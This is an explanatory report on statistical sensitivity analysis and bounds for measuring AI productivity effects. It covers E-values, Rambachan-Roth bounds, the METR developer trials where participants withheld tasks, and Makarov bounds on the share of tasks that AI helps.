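A team times a task at 40 minutes with AI and estimates that it would have taken 100 minutes without. Two things could be wrong. The estimate may be too high by a factor k, so that the true unaided time is 100/k minutes, and a share r of the AI-assisted results may need a full redo by hand, which takes the true unaided time. The average time with AI is then 40 + r × 100/k minutes, and AI saves time only if

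40 + 100r/k < 100/k, or r < 1 − 0.4k.

This line is the breakdown frontier. Masten and Poirier call the area beneath it, where the conclusion holds, the robust region.

| Inflation factor k | True time without AI (minutes) | Rework at which AI stops saving time | Rework at which AI no longer halves the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60% | 10% |
| 1.25 | 80 | 50% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 67 | 40% | AI never halves it |
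| 2 | 50 | 20% | AI never halves it |
| 2.5 | 40 | 0% | AI never halves it |

Each 0.1 increase in k lowers the tolerable rework, r, by 4 percentage points. Varying one parameter at a time would miss this. With no rework, AI saves time until k reaches 2.5, and with an accurate estimate (k = 1), it saves time until r reaches 60%. So k = 1.8 and r = 35% each look safe separately, but together they give 59 minutes with AI, compared with 56 without.

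The frontier also makes it easy to check a range of beliefs. If the team is confident that k lies between 1 and 1.5 and r between 10% and 30%, it only needs to check the highest values of both, because the saving falls as either parameter rises. At k = 1.5 and r = 30%, AI still saves about 7 minutes, so the conclusion holds across the whole range, though the saving could be anything from 7 to 50 minutes. If k could be as high as 2, the worst case is a loss of 5 minutes.

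Masten and Poirier draw their own frontier for a study of young men in northern Uganda, some of whom rebels had abducted and forced to fight. To estimate the share who would earn more if not abducted, they assume that abduction was as good as random among youths of similar age and household size, and that a man's rank in the earnings distribution would be the same with and without abduction. Under both assumptions, the estimate is 67%. The weaker conclusion that at least half would earn more still holds if the rank assumption fails for about a quarter of the men, provided abduction was exactly random. Once c, the allowed departure from random abduction, reaches 0.03, that conclusion requires the rank assumption to hold for everyone.

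### Tools for studies without random assignment

Most data on AI at work come from people who chose whether to use it. The usual worry is a confounder, an unrecorded factor that affects both that choice and the result. Statisticians have several ways to express how strong a confounder would have to be to change the conclusion, and the right one depends on how the study reached its estimate.

Matched pairs suit the gamma (Γ) of the statistician Paul Rosenbaum. A researcher pairs each task done with AI with a similar one done without. If the recorded features capture everything relevant, each member of a pair was equally likely to be the AI task. Γ allows their odds of AI use to differ by a hidden factor of up to Γ, so the chance that a particular member was the AI task lies between

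1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ).

The researcher recalculates the p-value under the least favourable chance in that range and raises Γ until the result is no longer significant. For example, if the AI task was faster in 65 of 100 pairs, the one-sided p-value is about 0.002 at Γ = 1. The p-value passes 0.05 at a Γ of about 1.3, so a hidden factor that raised the odds of AI use by 30% could explain the result.

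For linear regression, Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett devised the robustness value. With t for the t-statistic on AI use and df for the degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of observations minus the number of coefficients), let f = |t|/√df. Then

RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²).

A regression with t = 5 and 400 degrees of freedom gives f = 0.25 and RV = 0.22. A confounder that explained 22% of the remaining variation in both AI use and the outcome would reduce the estimate to zero, and one that explained less than 22% of each could not.

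The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, applies to ratios. For an estimated risk ratio RR above 1, as *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) sets out in a study of how language models compare entities, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

The E-value is the minimum strength of association, expressed as a ratio, that a confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to account for the whole effect. For an outcome such as time in minutes, researchers first convert the difference into an approximate ratio, exp(0.91 × d), where d is the difference measured in standard deviations.

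The E-value suits a recent observational study of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) followed 16,223 Microsoft software engineers for 43 weeks in 2025 and counted their completed pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted to a project. The model compares each engineer's weeks of heavy Copilot use with the same engineer's weeks without it, adjusts for events that affected everyone in a given week, and holds coding time and browser time constant. After these adjustments, engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their heaviest weeks of use. Because the model holds coding time constant, this figure excludes any hours that Copilot saved.

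Heilman and colleagues do not report an E-value, but their ratio of 1.405 gives an E-value of 2.16, and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, 1.375, gives 2.09. Suppose the confounder is an easy batch of work. To explain the whole ratio, easy weeks would have to be at least 2.16 times as common among heavy-Copilot weeks as among weeks without Copilot, and an easy week would have to multiply pull requests by at least 2.16. If both figures were exactly 2.16, every heavy-Copilot week would have to be easy, along with 46% of the weeks without Copilot.

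The two associations need not be equal. If a is the confounder's association with Copilot use and b is its association with output, the confounder can inflate the ratio by at most ab/(a + b − 1). The values of a and b that bring this to 1.405 form a breakdown frontier, and the E-value is the point on it where a = b. A confounder that raises output by a factor of 1.8 could explain the result if it were 2.85 times as common in heavy weeks. Confounders too weak to explain the whole result could still account for a large part of it. With both associations at 1.5, the true gain could be as low as 25%, which can't be seen from the E-value alone.

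Before-and-after comparisons need something else, because they rely on parallel trends. Under this assumption, the people who adopted AI would have changed over time just as the non-adopters did, had they not adopted. Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth (2023) index failures of the assumption in two ways. Let δₜ be the gap between the two groups in period t that would have opened without AI, starting from zero in the last period before adoption. Their relative-magnitudes restriction is

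|δₜ₊₁ − δₜ| ≤ M̄ × (the largest change in the gap between neighbouring periods before adoption)

for every period after adoption. At M̄ = 1, the groups may drift apart as fast after adoption as they ever did before it. Suppose the gap never moved by more than 2 pull requests a month before adoption. A gap of 6 in the first month afterwards survives until M̄ = 3. But if the gap is still 6 in the third month, the conclusion for that month breaks down at M̄ = 1, because three months of drift can add up to it.

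*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) shows how low these numbers can be. Its estimated effect on daily Reddit comments stays statistically significant only up to M̄ = 0.30, and its estimate for the number of commenters only up to 0.50. A drift about half as large as the worst one before the change would therefore be enough to make either result statistically insignificant.

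The other restriction suits groups that were already moving apart steadily. It limits how much the slope of the gap can change from one period to the next:

|(δₜ₊₁ − δₜ) − (δₜ − δₜ₋₁)| ≤ M.

At M = 0, the analyst assumes the old drift continues in a straight line and subtracts it. *Channel Adoption Pathways and Post-Adoption Behavior* (2025), a study of how customers' spending changes when they adopt a new sales channel, uses this version because spending by adopters and offline-only customers had not moved in parallel before adoption.

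These bounds apply to the design of a second Microsoft study. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) examined engineers who, in the week of 5 January 2026, used Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, two semi-autonomous programming tools. They used the output of engineers who used neither tool to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without the tools. Over the next 115 days, the adopters merged 24.0% more than predicted, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

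Murphy-Hill and colleagues report no Rambachan-Roth bounds, but their placebo test gives a rough substitute. When they pretended that the tools had arrived on 6 October 2025, the same method gave an effect of −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to +8.6%. If the adopters had drifted upwards after January by 10.6 points, the size of the interval's limit furthest from zero, the gain would still be about 13%. The drift would have to be more than twice that size to reduce the estimate to zero, but a drift 1.4 times that size would bring the lower end of the estimate's interval to zero.

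The placebo cannot detect a problem that begins at adoption. Engineers who tried a new tool in the first week of January may have done so because they had a lot of coding to do that spring, and their October output would not show it. A sensible M̄ for this study therefore has to allow for drift larger than any before adoption.

### What counts as a large departure?

The E-value is calculated from the risk ratio alone, so a ratio of 1.405 always gives an E-value of 2.16, whether the researchers adjusted for fifty confounders or none. It re-expresses the size of the effect and contains no information about how much confounding is likely.

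An E-value is not large or small in itself, but some researchers judge it against a fixed cut-off. *Climate-resilient electric vehicle charging infrastructure for sustainable cities* (2026) treats any E-value above 1.2 as good resistance to confounding, while *Causal Inference of Blood Pressure Reduction and Coronary Heart Disease Risk* (2026) uses a cut-off of 2.0 at the lower confidence limit. Inverting the E-value formula gives RR = E²/(2E − 1), so an E-value of 1.2 corresponds to a risk ratio of 1.03 and an E-value of 2.0 to one of 1.33. Under the lower cut-off, a 3% effect counts as robust. Fixed cut-offs are equally unsuitable for the other parameters in this section, since neither Γ = 1.3 nor c = 0.07 is large or small in itself.

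The best reply is to use the measured variables as a scale. *Robust Causal Inference for EHR-based Studies of Point Exposures with Missingness* (2025), which estimates the effect of weight-loss surgery from medical records, finds E-values above 2 and notes that none of the confounders it measured had associations that strong. Masten and Poirier do something similar for c by dropping one recorded feature at a time and seeing how far the predicted chance of treatment moves. In the Ugandan data, it moves by up to 0.0625 without age and up to 0.0403 without household size. The conclusion that escaping abduction does not lower average wages breaks down at c = 0.041, so an unrecorded factor as informative as age could undo it. Masten and Poirier therefore judge the conclusion not robust.

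The Copilot study can supply part of such a scale. In the model of Heilman and colleagues, each extra hour of coding per week is associated with about 2% more pull requests. To multiply output by 2.16, a confounder would need to have as large an effect as about 37 extra hours of coding per week. That is a demanding standard, but the comparison also requires a measure of how strongly coding time is associated with Copilot use, which the paper does not report.

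Measured covariates are also a poor guide when the hidden factor is of a different kind. The most likely hidden factor here is the type of work. An engineer may submit ten small fixes one week and a single large feature the next, so the type of work could plausibly change the number of pull requests by a factor of two. Heilman and colleagues name easier tasks as a remaining threat, but they also have evidence against it. The gain rose to 58% when they excluded changes only to documentation and configuration files, and it was 70% for pull requests that touched seven or more files. Easier work would more likely have shown up in small changes. File counts are a crude measure of difficulty, so the choice of tasks could still explain some of the 40.5%, but it would have to be an unusually strong confounder to explain all of it.

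A validation sample, in which researchers obtain the missing quantity for some people, is a more direct way to judge how large the parameter might be. Kline and Santos found one in a 1973 survey that the government had linked to tax records, which showed what people who had not reported their earnings actually earned. For men in their forties, the group in the census analysis, the parameter was estimated at 0.09 in one model. That is below 0.175 but above 0.05, so the change in the 1980s appears to hold but the one in the 1990s does not. However, a more flexible model, which they suspect of fitting noise, gave 0.39, which is too high for either to hold. The sample was also years older than the census data, and only 7% of its answers were missing, compared with about a quarter in the census.

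Masten and Poirier write that what counts as a large departure is an old and still open question, and note that a conclusion can be robust on one measure of departure and fragile on another. This is a reason to choose measurable parameters. A company can estimate k in the 40-minute example by having people do a random selection of tasks without AI, whereas nobody can directly observe the strength of an unknown confounder. If those tasks averaged 70 minutes, give or take 10, k would lie between 1.25 and 1.67, and AI would save time as long as less than a third of its results needed redoing.

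## What do developer trials show when people refuse to work without AI?

A trial that randomly assigns some tasks to be done without AI works only if participants agree to do them that way. METR has run two such trials with open-source developers, one in early 2025 and one that began in August 2025. In the second trial, so many developers objected to working without AI that METR (2026) said the data were unreliable evidence of AI's current effect.

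### The first trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on the large, mature projects used in the trial. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After these forecasts, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and recorded their own times. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

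The main estimate comes from the regression

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + error,

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer was free to use it and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. Including the forecast makes the estimate more precise because it accounts for much of the difference in difficulty between tasks. It can't introduce bias, because the developers made their forecasts before the coin flip. The time ratio is exp(β), which came to 1.19, so tasks took 19% longer with AI.

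The trial estimates the effect of allowing developers to use AI. In the screen recordings that the team labelled, developers used no AI in about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed, and used it in 3 of the 54 tasks where it was forbidden.

Developers did not notice the slowdown. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%.

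### The second trial

The follow-up used newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which carry out many steps of a task on their own. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, many from smaller and younger projects. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks.

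| Group | Developers | Pay per hour | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning | 10 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new | 47 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The time ratios in the second trial are 0.82 for returning developers and 0.96 for new ones. Both intervals are consistent with AI making no difference.

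The estimate fell from 1.19 to 0.82 within a year. The tools probably improved, and METR thinks so too, partly because of conversations with participants. But METR regards the second trial as only very weak evidence about the size of the change, because only ten of the sixteen original developers returned, at a third of the pay, and they may have submitted different kinds of task. One of the sixteen had already told Becker and colleagues that they were unlikely to join another round because they didn't want to lose AI on half of their work.

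### Why developers kept tasks back

In METR's survey, 30% to 50% of developers said they had kept tasks out of the second trial. One developer explained that they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

A hypothetical example shows how the pay cut could have made this worse. Suppose the first of these developers values an hour at $100 and would otherwise do the 2-hour task with AI, unpaid. If the developer submits the task to the trial, it is equally likely to take 2 hours or 20, an average of 11. The 9 extra hours are worth $900 to the developer. At $150 an hour, the trial pays $1,650 on average, so the developer submits the task, but at $50 an hour it pays only $550, so the developer withholds it.

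More generally, if a developer values an hour at v dollars and expects a task to take B times as long without AI, submitting the task is worthwhile only if the hourly pay exceeds

v × (B − 1)/(B + 1).

If v is $100 and pay is $50, the developer withholds every task they expect AI to speed up more than threefold. At any pay above $100, they withhold nothing. Real developers may also simply dislike manual work, so higher pay might not bring back every withheld task. METR thinks the main cause of the withholding was developers' higher expectations of AI, and that lower pay probably contributed. In the formula the two interact, because raising B matters only when pay is below v.

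### Missing before the coin flip, and missing after it

Tasks that developers never submit are missing from both conditions, as are all the tasks of developers who decline to join. The coin flip still makes the remaining tasks comparable, so 0.96 is a fair estimate for the tasks that the new recruits submitted. Selection at this stage changes which developers and tasks the result describes. The estimate is too low or too high only as an answer to a wider question, such as how much AI changes the time these developers need for all their work.

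If developers abandon tasks after random assignment, the comparison can be biased. Some developers in the second trial were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. Suppose AI has no effect, and half of the tasks take 1 hour and half take 5, so the average should be 3 hours with or without AI. If developers abandon a third of the 5-hour tasks when they can't use AI, the remaining no-AI tasks average 2.6 hours, and AI appears to cause a 15% slowdown. If they instead abandon a third of the 1-hour tasks, the no-AI average rises to 3.4 hours, and AI appears to save 12%. Adjusting for forecasts of task time removes only part of this error because the forecasts are imperfect. In the first trial, their correlation with actual times was 0.59 for tasks without AI.

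Refusal to work without AI looks like a small problem in the first trial. Developers left 7 no-AI tasks and 6 AI tasks unfinished, and those who finished everything show a slowdown of 21%. They also deliberately dropped 24 tasks, 11 of them because the work turned out to be too hard, and told Becker and colleagues that the AI rules didn't influence these decisions. There is a small reason to doubt this, because a split as uneven as the 136 AI tasks and 110 no-AI tasks they finished would occur by chance about one time in ten. If all 24 dropped tasks had been no-AI tasks, the original split would have been almost even, at 142 to 141. A count of the dropped tasks by condition would show whether that happened.

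Another 27 tasks in the first trial were still waiting for review when the study ended, so their correction times were unknown. Becker and colleagues tested how much this could change the result by using near-worst-case bounds. They assumed an hour of corrections for every such task in one condition and none in the other, then swapped the two. The slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%, even though an hour is far above the average correction times of 15 minutes with AI and 9 without.

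METR's account of the second trial doesn't include the number of unfinished tasks in each condition. With those numbers, an analyst could apply Lee's trimming bounds, assuming that any task finished when AI is forbidden would also be finished if AI were allowed.

The recorded times are also less reliable in the second trial. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some found it hard to say how long a task had taken. If an agent runs for 40 minutes on a task that also needs 20 minutes of the developer's attention, the developer could record 60 minutes or 20. If the same task takes 60 minutes without AI, the first entry gives a time ratio of 1 and the second gives 0.33. METR judged unfinished tasks and unreliable timing less serious than the refusals and withheld tasks.

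### How much could the withheld tasks change the result?

Let w be the withheld tasks' share of all the hours that participants' work would take without AI, and let p be the time ratio on those tasks. For every hour of unaided work, the submitted tasks take 0.96 × (1 − w) hours with AI and the withheld ones take p × w. The time ratio for all the work is then

(1 − w) × 0.96 + w × p.

If w is 20% and p could be anything from 0.1 to 1, the overall ratio lies between 0.79 and 0.97. A ratio of 0.79 means AI makes developers about 1.27 times as fast, and 0.97 means 1.03 times. A p of 0.1 corresponds to the task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

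The formula also gives a breakdown frontier for claims that AI has a large effect. The table shows how much of the work developers must have withheld for a claimed overall speedup to be true.

| Time ratio on withheld tasks (p) | Share withheld for a 1.25x speedup | For 1.5x | For 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 34% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 24% | 44% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 64% | 100% |

The survey found that 30% to 50% of developers withheld tasks, but w is a share of hours. If all developers have equal amounts of work and half of them withheld tasks, a w of 34% would mean they withheld about two thirds of their work. If only 30% withheld tasks, w could not reach 34% even if they had submitted nothing. METR also believes that selection affected only a minority of tasks. An overall speedup of 1.5x among the new recruits is therefore possible, but it requires extreme values of both w and p. For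 the returning developers, whose ratio was 0.82, a w of 21% would be enough for a 1.5x speedup at p = 0.1.

The estimate needs another term for developers who declined to join the trial. Suppose they do a quarter of the work in the wider population and AI halves the time their work takes. If w is 20% and p is 0.3, the participants' ratio is 0.83, and the ratio for everybody is 0.75 × 0.83 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.75, which is a speedup of about 1.3x. The quarter is a guess, because METR doesn't report how many people declined. Those who did may also be the heaviest users of AI, the group METR most wants to learn about.

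These calculations treat 0.96 as a ratio of total hours, which is a simplification. The figure comes from a regression on log time, which estimates a geometric mean of time ratios, but only a ratio of total hours fits exactly into a formula that adds hours. For the returning developers, Lijo finds a saving of 18% with the log regression but 25% with a method that estimates the ratio of average times. If the new recruits' ratio of hours were 0.89 instead of 0.96, the range for w = 20% would move down to between 0.73 and 0.91.

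Sampling error matters as much as the withheld tasks do. The 95% interval for the new recruits' time ratio runs from 0.85 to 1.09. If we put those limits into the formula, again with w at 20% and p from 0.1 to 1, the range widens from 0.79–0.97 to 0.70–1.07.

### Is the estimate a lower bound on uplift?

METR concludes that its estimate is likely to be a lower bound on AI's true effect on these developers' productivity. In the formula, the overall time ratio is below 0.96 whenever p is below 0.96. The estimate is therefore a lower bound if AI speeds up the withheld tasks more than the submitted ones, even if that speedup is less than tenfold.

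The survey supports this as far as developers' intentions go, since they say they withheld the tasks where they would miss AI most. But they chose those tasks by how much they expected AI to help, and such expectations were badly wrong in the first trial, where developers forecast an average time saving of 24% but AI slowed them down by 19%.

METR's argument depends only on the forecasts ranking tasks roughly correctly, so an error that inflates every forecast by the same amount does not affect it. The ranking was roughly right in the first trial. Becker and colleagues sorted the tasks into three groups by forecast time saving and found that the slowdown was smaller in each group with a higher forecast. AI did not slow developers down in the top group, where they expected to save at least a third of their time. This is modest evidence, because Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was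 too small for firm conclusions about such subgroups.

A public reanalysis of the second trial's data found a similar pattern. AI reduced time by about 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. For the developer whom AI helped most, the estimated saving was 25%. The analyst had looked for a cutoff that produced a large contrast, so the gap between 12% and 5% may be exaggerated. The analyst also estimated an overall saving of 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data.

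The ranking evidence therefore favours METR's claim about the direction of the error, but it suggests a fairly small correction. In the first trial, the time ratio in the top group was about 1, roughly 16% below the overall ratio of 1.19. If the time ratio for the withheld tasks in the second trial were also 16% below average, p would be about 0.81. With w at 20%, the overall saving would then rise from 4% to 7%. If the withheld tasks instead resembled the tasks in the reanalysis where AI saved 12%, the overall saving would rise to only 6%.

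Neither trial can show whether this pattern extends to tasks where developers expect a tenfold gain, because developers tend to withhold those tasks. AI may make developers ten times faster on some of them. METR notes that some developers report very high speedups, but that such reports can be quite unreliable.

People may also refuse to work without AI for reasons unrelated to speed. After the first trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, although AI had slowed the group down on average. Some said working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference. If developers withhold the tasks that are most tedious by hand, p could be above 0.96, and METR's estimate would then overstate the average saving. With w at 20%, the 4% saving disappears once p reaches 1.16. The average time ratio in the first trial was higher than 1.16, though the developers were using older tools.

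METR's statement is more likely right than wrong, because developers gave expected speed as a reason for withholding tasks and their rankings had some value in both trials. But the bound is an estimate with sampling error, and the 95% interval for each group in the second trial extends to a 9% slowdown. Even a reader who accepts the full selection argument can conclude with the usual confidence only that AI did not slow these developers by more than 9% on average.

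### Trials that people might agree to join

METR listed six possible ways forward in February 2026. One is to run shorter, more intensive trials with better pay, which should reduce both the withholding of tasks and refusals. Another is to randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then have less reason to withhold tasks, but more would probably refuse to join, since they might have to do all their work in the trial without AI.

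Randomising developers would also make the estimate less precise, and it is already imprecise. Lijo calculates that the first trial had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about 25% or larger. To have the same chance of detecting a 10% effect, METR would need about 1,350 tasks, and about 88 developers if the number of developers grew in proportion to the number of tasks.

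Three of the other options are records of how developers use AI, questionnaires, and tests of what AI agents can do alone. None of these requires anyone to give up AI, but with each, researchers have to assume how long the work would take without AI or rely on self-reports. Questionnaires could still help in planning a trial. METR's 2026 survey asked technical workers how much money they would accept to go without AI tools, which is close to the amount a trial would have to pay them.

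The last option is to give everyone the same task, so participants cannot choose. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) is a pilot of this design, with the important difference that everyone had AI. Participants were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours of active human time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

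Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, so that reason for refusing no longer applied. Counting only active human time also excludes the hours when an agent runs and the developer does something else. But the pilot estimates the advantage of one model over another, on one task. To get Fable 5's uplift over no AI, an analyst would have to multiply 1.8 by Opus 4.6's speedup over unaided work, which the pilot did not measure. If that speedup could be anywhere from 0.9x to 3x, Fable 5's would be between 1.6x and 5.4x. Even this calculation assumes that someone without AI would eventually reach the same result.

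A trial in which developers choose their own tasks could instead measure what they withhold. Before recruiting anyone, METR could ask developers to list all their planned work with forecast times, then estimate w by comparing the list with what they later submit. METR could then pick some of the withheld tasks at random and offer much higher pay for letting a coin flip decide whether each is done with AI. If developers accepted and completed them, comparing the tasks done with and without AI would give an estimate of p.

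## On what share of tasks does AI help?

Even if METR's developers had withheld no tasks, finished them all and timed their work exactly, the trial would have identified how much AI changed their average time but not the share of tasks on which AI made them faster. That share matters to anyone deciding which work to give to AI, because a 10% average saving could come from small gains on every task or from a few very large gains that outweigh losses on all the others.

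In METR's trials, developers did each task once, and each task was assigned at random to be done with or without AI. The times recorded in each condition are therefore a fair sample for that condition, but no task has a recorded time in both. *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects* (2026) gives this as the reason that the joint distribution of the two results is generally not identifiable.

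### Two pairings of the same four times

Suppose that in a very large trial, tasks take 20, 40, 60 or 80 minutes without AI and 10, 30, 50 or 70 minutes with it, and that the four times in each group are equally common. The average falls from 50 minutes to 40. Here are two ways to pair those times.

| Task | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI, first pairing | Minutes with AI, second pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
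| A | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Share of tasks on which AI is faster | | 100% | 25% |

In the first pairing, AI saves 10 minutes on every task. In the second, it adds 10 minutes to three tasks and saves 70 minutes on the fourth. A trial in which each task is done once would produce the same data in both cases, however large the trial.

The share cannot fall below 25%. A quarter of tasks take 10 minutes or less with AI, and none do without it, so on at least a quarter of tasks AI must be faster. The same reasoning works at any cut-off t, and the cut-off with the largest gap gives the lower limit. Reversing the roles of the two conditions gives the upper limit. With T(1) for the time with AI and T(0) for the time without,

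max over t of [P(T(1) ≤ t) − P(T(0) ≤ t)] ≤ share helped ≤ 1 − max over t of [P(T(0) ≤ t) − P(T(1) < t)].

These are the Makarov bounds. Andrey Kolmogorov posed the underlying problem, and Makarov and Rüschendorf solved it independently in the early 1980s. The bounds are sharp, and the two pairings in the example attain them, at 25% and 100%.

Even if a trial finds no difference between the set of task times with AI and the set without it, we learn little about the share of tasks AI helps. Suppose 100 tasks take 100 different times without AI, and the same 100 times appear with AI. AI could have made no difference to any task. It could also have helped on 99% of them, by reducing each of the 99 longer tasks to the next shorter time and making the shortest task take the longest time.

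Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, showed that the formula for bounds that Fan and Park introduced to the study of treatment effects in 2010 can give needlessly wide bounds when outcomes take only a few values, so that ties are common. In their example, with outcomes of 0, 1 or 2, the treatment lowers the outcome for between 40% and 70% of people, but the older formula gives a lower limit of 20%. The same problem can arise with self-reported task times, since people tend to round them.

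For yes-or-no results, the bounds depend only on the success rates with and without AI. In Hong and colleagues' cell-culture task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with LLMs and 55.3% without, counting dropouts as failures. LLM access therefore turned failure into success for between 13.6% and 44.7% of participants. The upper bound assumes that it helped everyone who would have failed without it, in which case it also turned success into failure for 31.2%.

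### Between 2.6% and 82.1% of METR's tasks

Lijo applied the bounds to the 246 tasks in METR's early-2025 trial and found that AI helped on between 2.6% and 82.1% of them. Before comparing the times with and without AI, Lijo divided each one by the developer's forecast for that task, which removes much of the variation in task size. A task's forecast is the same with or without AI, so dividing by it doesn't change which of the task's two times is shorter.

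So the 19% slowdown could have occurred even if AI helped on most tasks. For example, AI could have saved time on four tasks in five and lost much more on the fifth. Becker and colleagues also report that 75% of the developers were slower with AI, but a developer who is slower on average may still be faster on most tasks. A LessWrong post, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, likewise concludes that the trial was compatible with both large speedups and large slowdowns.

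The 2.6% and 82.1% limits are plug-in bounds, meaning that Lijo treated the observed times as the full distributions. Lijo gave no margin of error. The lower limit comes from a gap of 2.6 percentage points, or between three and four of the 136 tasks done with AI. With samples this small, the gap between two observed shares can have a standard error of about 6 points, so the true lower limit could be zero and the true upper limit above 90%. Chance also tends to make the largest observed gap bigger than the largest true one, so plug-in bounds are on average too close together. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) provides a margin of error for such bounds.

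The same method also gives ranges this wide on data other than METR's. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) shows only that, by one measure, between 28% and 96% of borrowers gained from structured payments.

### Three numbers called "the speedup"

Since the share is so uncertain, most studies report an average instead. Three different averages go by the name of "the speedup":

- The mean of ratios takes each task's time ratio, T(1)/T(0), and averages them.
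- The geometric mean ratio averages the logarithms of those ratios and converts the result back. A regression on log time estimates this.
- The ratio of means divides the average time with AI by the average time without it, so long tasks count for more.

The table compares them on the two tasks from the start of the report (10 minutes becoming 15, and 100 becoming 60), the four tasks above, and a simulated population that Lijo designed.

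| Summary | Two tasks | Four tasks, first pairing | Four tasks, second pairing | Lijo's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of ratios | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.01 | 1.21 |
| Geometric mean ratio | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.11 |
| Ratio of means | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

In Lijo's simulation, AI lengthens the typical task by about 10% but saves proportionally more on longer tasks, so total hours fall by 10%.

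The four-task columns show another problem with the mean of ratios: it depends on how the times in the two conditions are paired. A trial in which each task is done once can therefore only bound this mean. The other two averages need no pairing, because the average log ratio is the difference between the average log times in the two conditions.

Becker and colleagues define their target as a ratio of means but estimate it by regression on log time. The two agree if the scatter of times around the regression line does not depend on AI or on the forecast. Lijo found that times varied slightly more with AI, with a standard deviation of 0.66 on the log scale compared with 0.60. More scatter means more very long tasks, which add a lot to total hours. If log times follow a normal distribution, the ratio of means is

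1.188 × exp((0.66² − 0.60²)/2) ≈ 1.23,

so scatter alone turns a 19% slowdown into about 23%. A Poisson regression, which models the average time directly, gives 24%.

| Summary | Extra time with AI, adjusted for forecasts (95% interval) | Unadjusted (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean ratio | 18.8% (−0.2% to 41.6%) | 23.0% (0.8% to 50.0%) |
| Ratio of means | 24.0% (0.4% to 53.2%) | 33.7% (8.7% to 64.4%) |

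The unadjusted figures are higher because the tasks randomly assigned to the AI condition happened to be longer, with an average forecast of 116 minutes compared with 106. The adjusted figures are better to use, and of those, 24% is more appropriate than 19% for a manager budgeting hours.

### Why sixteen developers make the interval uncertain

METR's published interval for the 18.8% estimate, 1.6% to 39.0%, excludes zero, while Lijo's interval in the table above just includes zero. Lijo left out one developer at a time, measured how much the estimate moved, and used a multiplier of 2.13 instead of the usual 1.96 because there were only 16 developers.

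If AI suits some developers better than others, 15 tasks by one person provide less information about AI's general effect than 15 tasks by 15 people. Sixteen people are also too few to estimate well how much the effect varies between people. Lijo simulated trials with 16 workers doing 15 tasks each. The 95% confidence intervals that treated tasks as independent contained the true effect only 88% of the time. Resampling whole workers raised this to 91%, and the leave-one-out method reached 95%.

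The right interval depends partly on whom the result is meant to describe. Becker and colleagues point out that they did not choose their developers at random and that they randomized tasks rather than developers, so an analyst need not group the tasks by developer. That is reasonable if the estimate concerns only these 16 people, but a claim about similar developers has to account for chance differences in who took part.

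### On how many tasks is a model reliable?

Companies also want to know what share of tasks they can rely on a model to do alone. Suppose a task counts as reliable if at least 90% of the model's drafts would pass inspection. Unlike a developer, a model can attempt the same task many times without remembering earlier attempts. But a limited number of drafts per task still leaves a range of possible values for the share of reliable tasks, even with infinitely many tasks.

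Suppose we see one draft per task and 80% pass. The model might have an 80% success rate on every task, in which case no task is reliable, or it might have a 90% success rate on 89% of tasks and always fail on the rest. With a second draft per task, we also see how often both pass, which equals the average of the squared success rate. In general, if p is a task's success rate, k drafts per task identify only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ. These are the first k moments of the distribution of p, and *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) explains that any two distributions with the same first k moments produce the same data.

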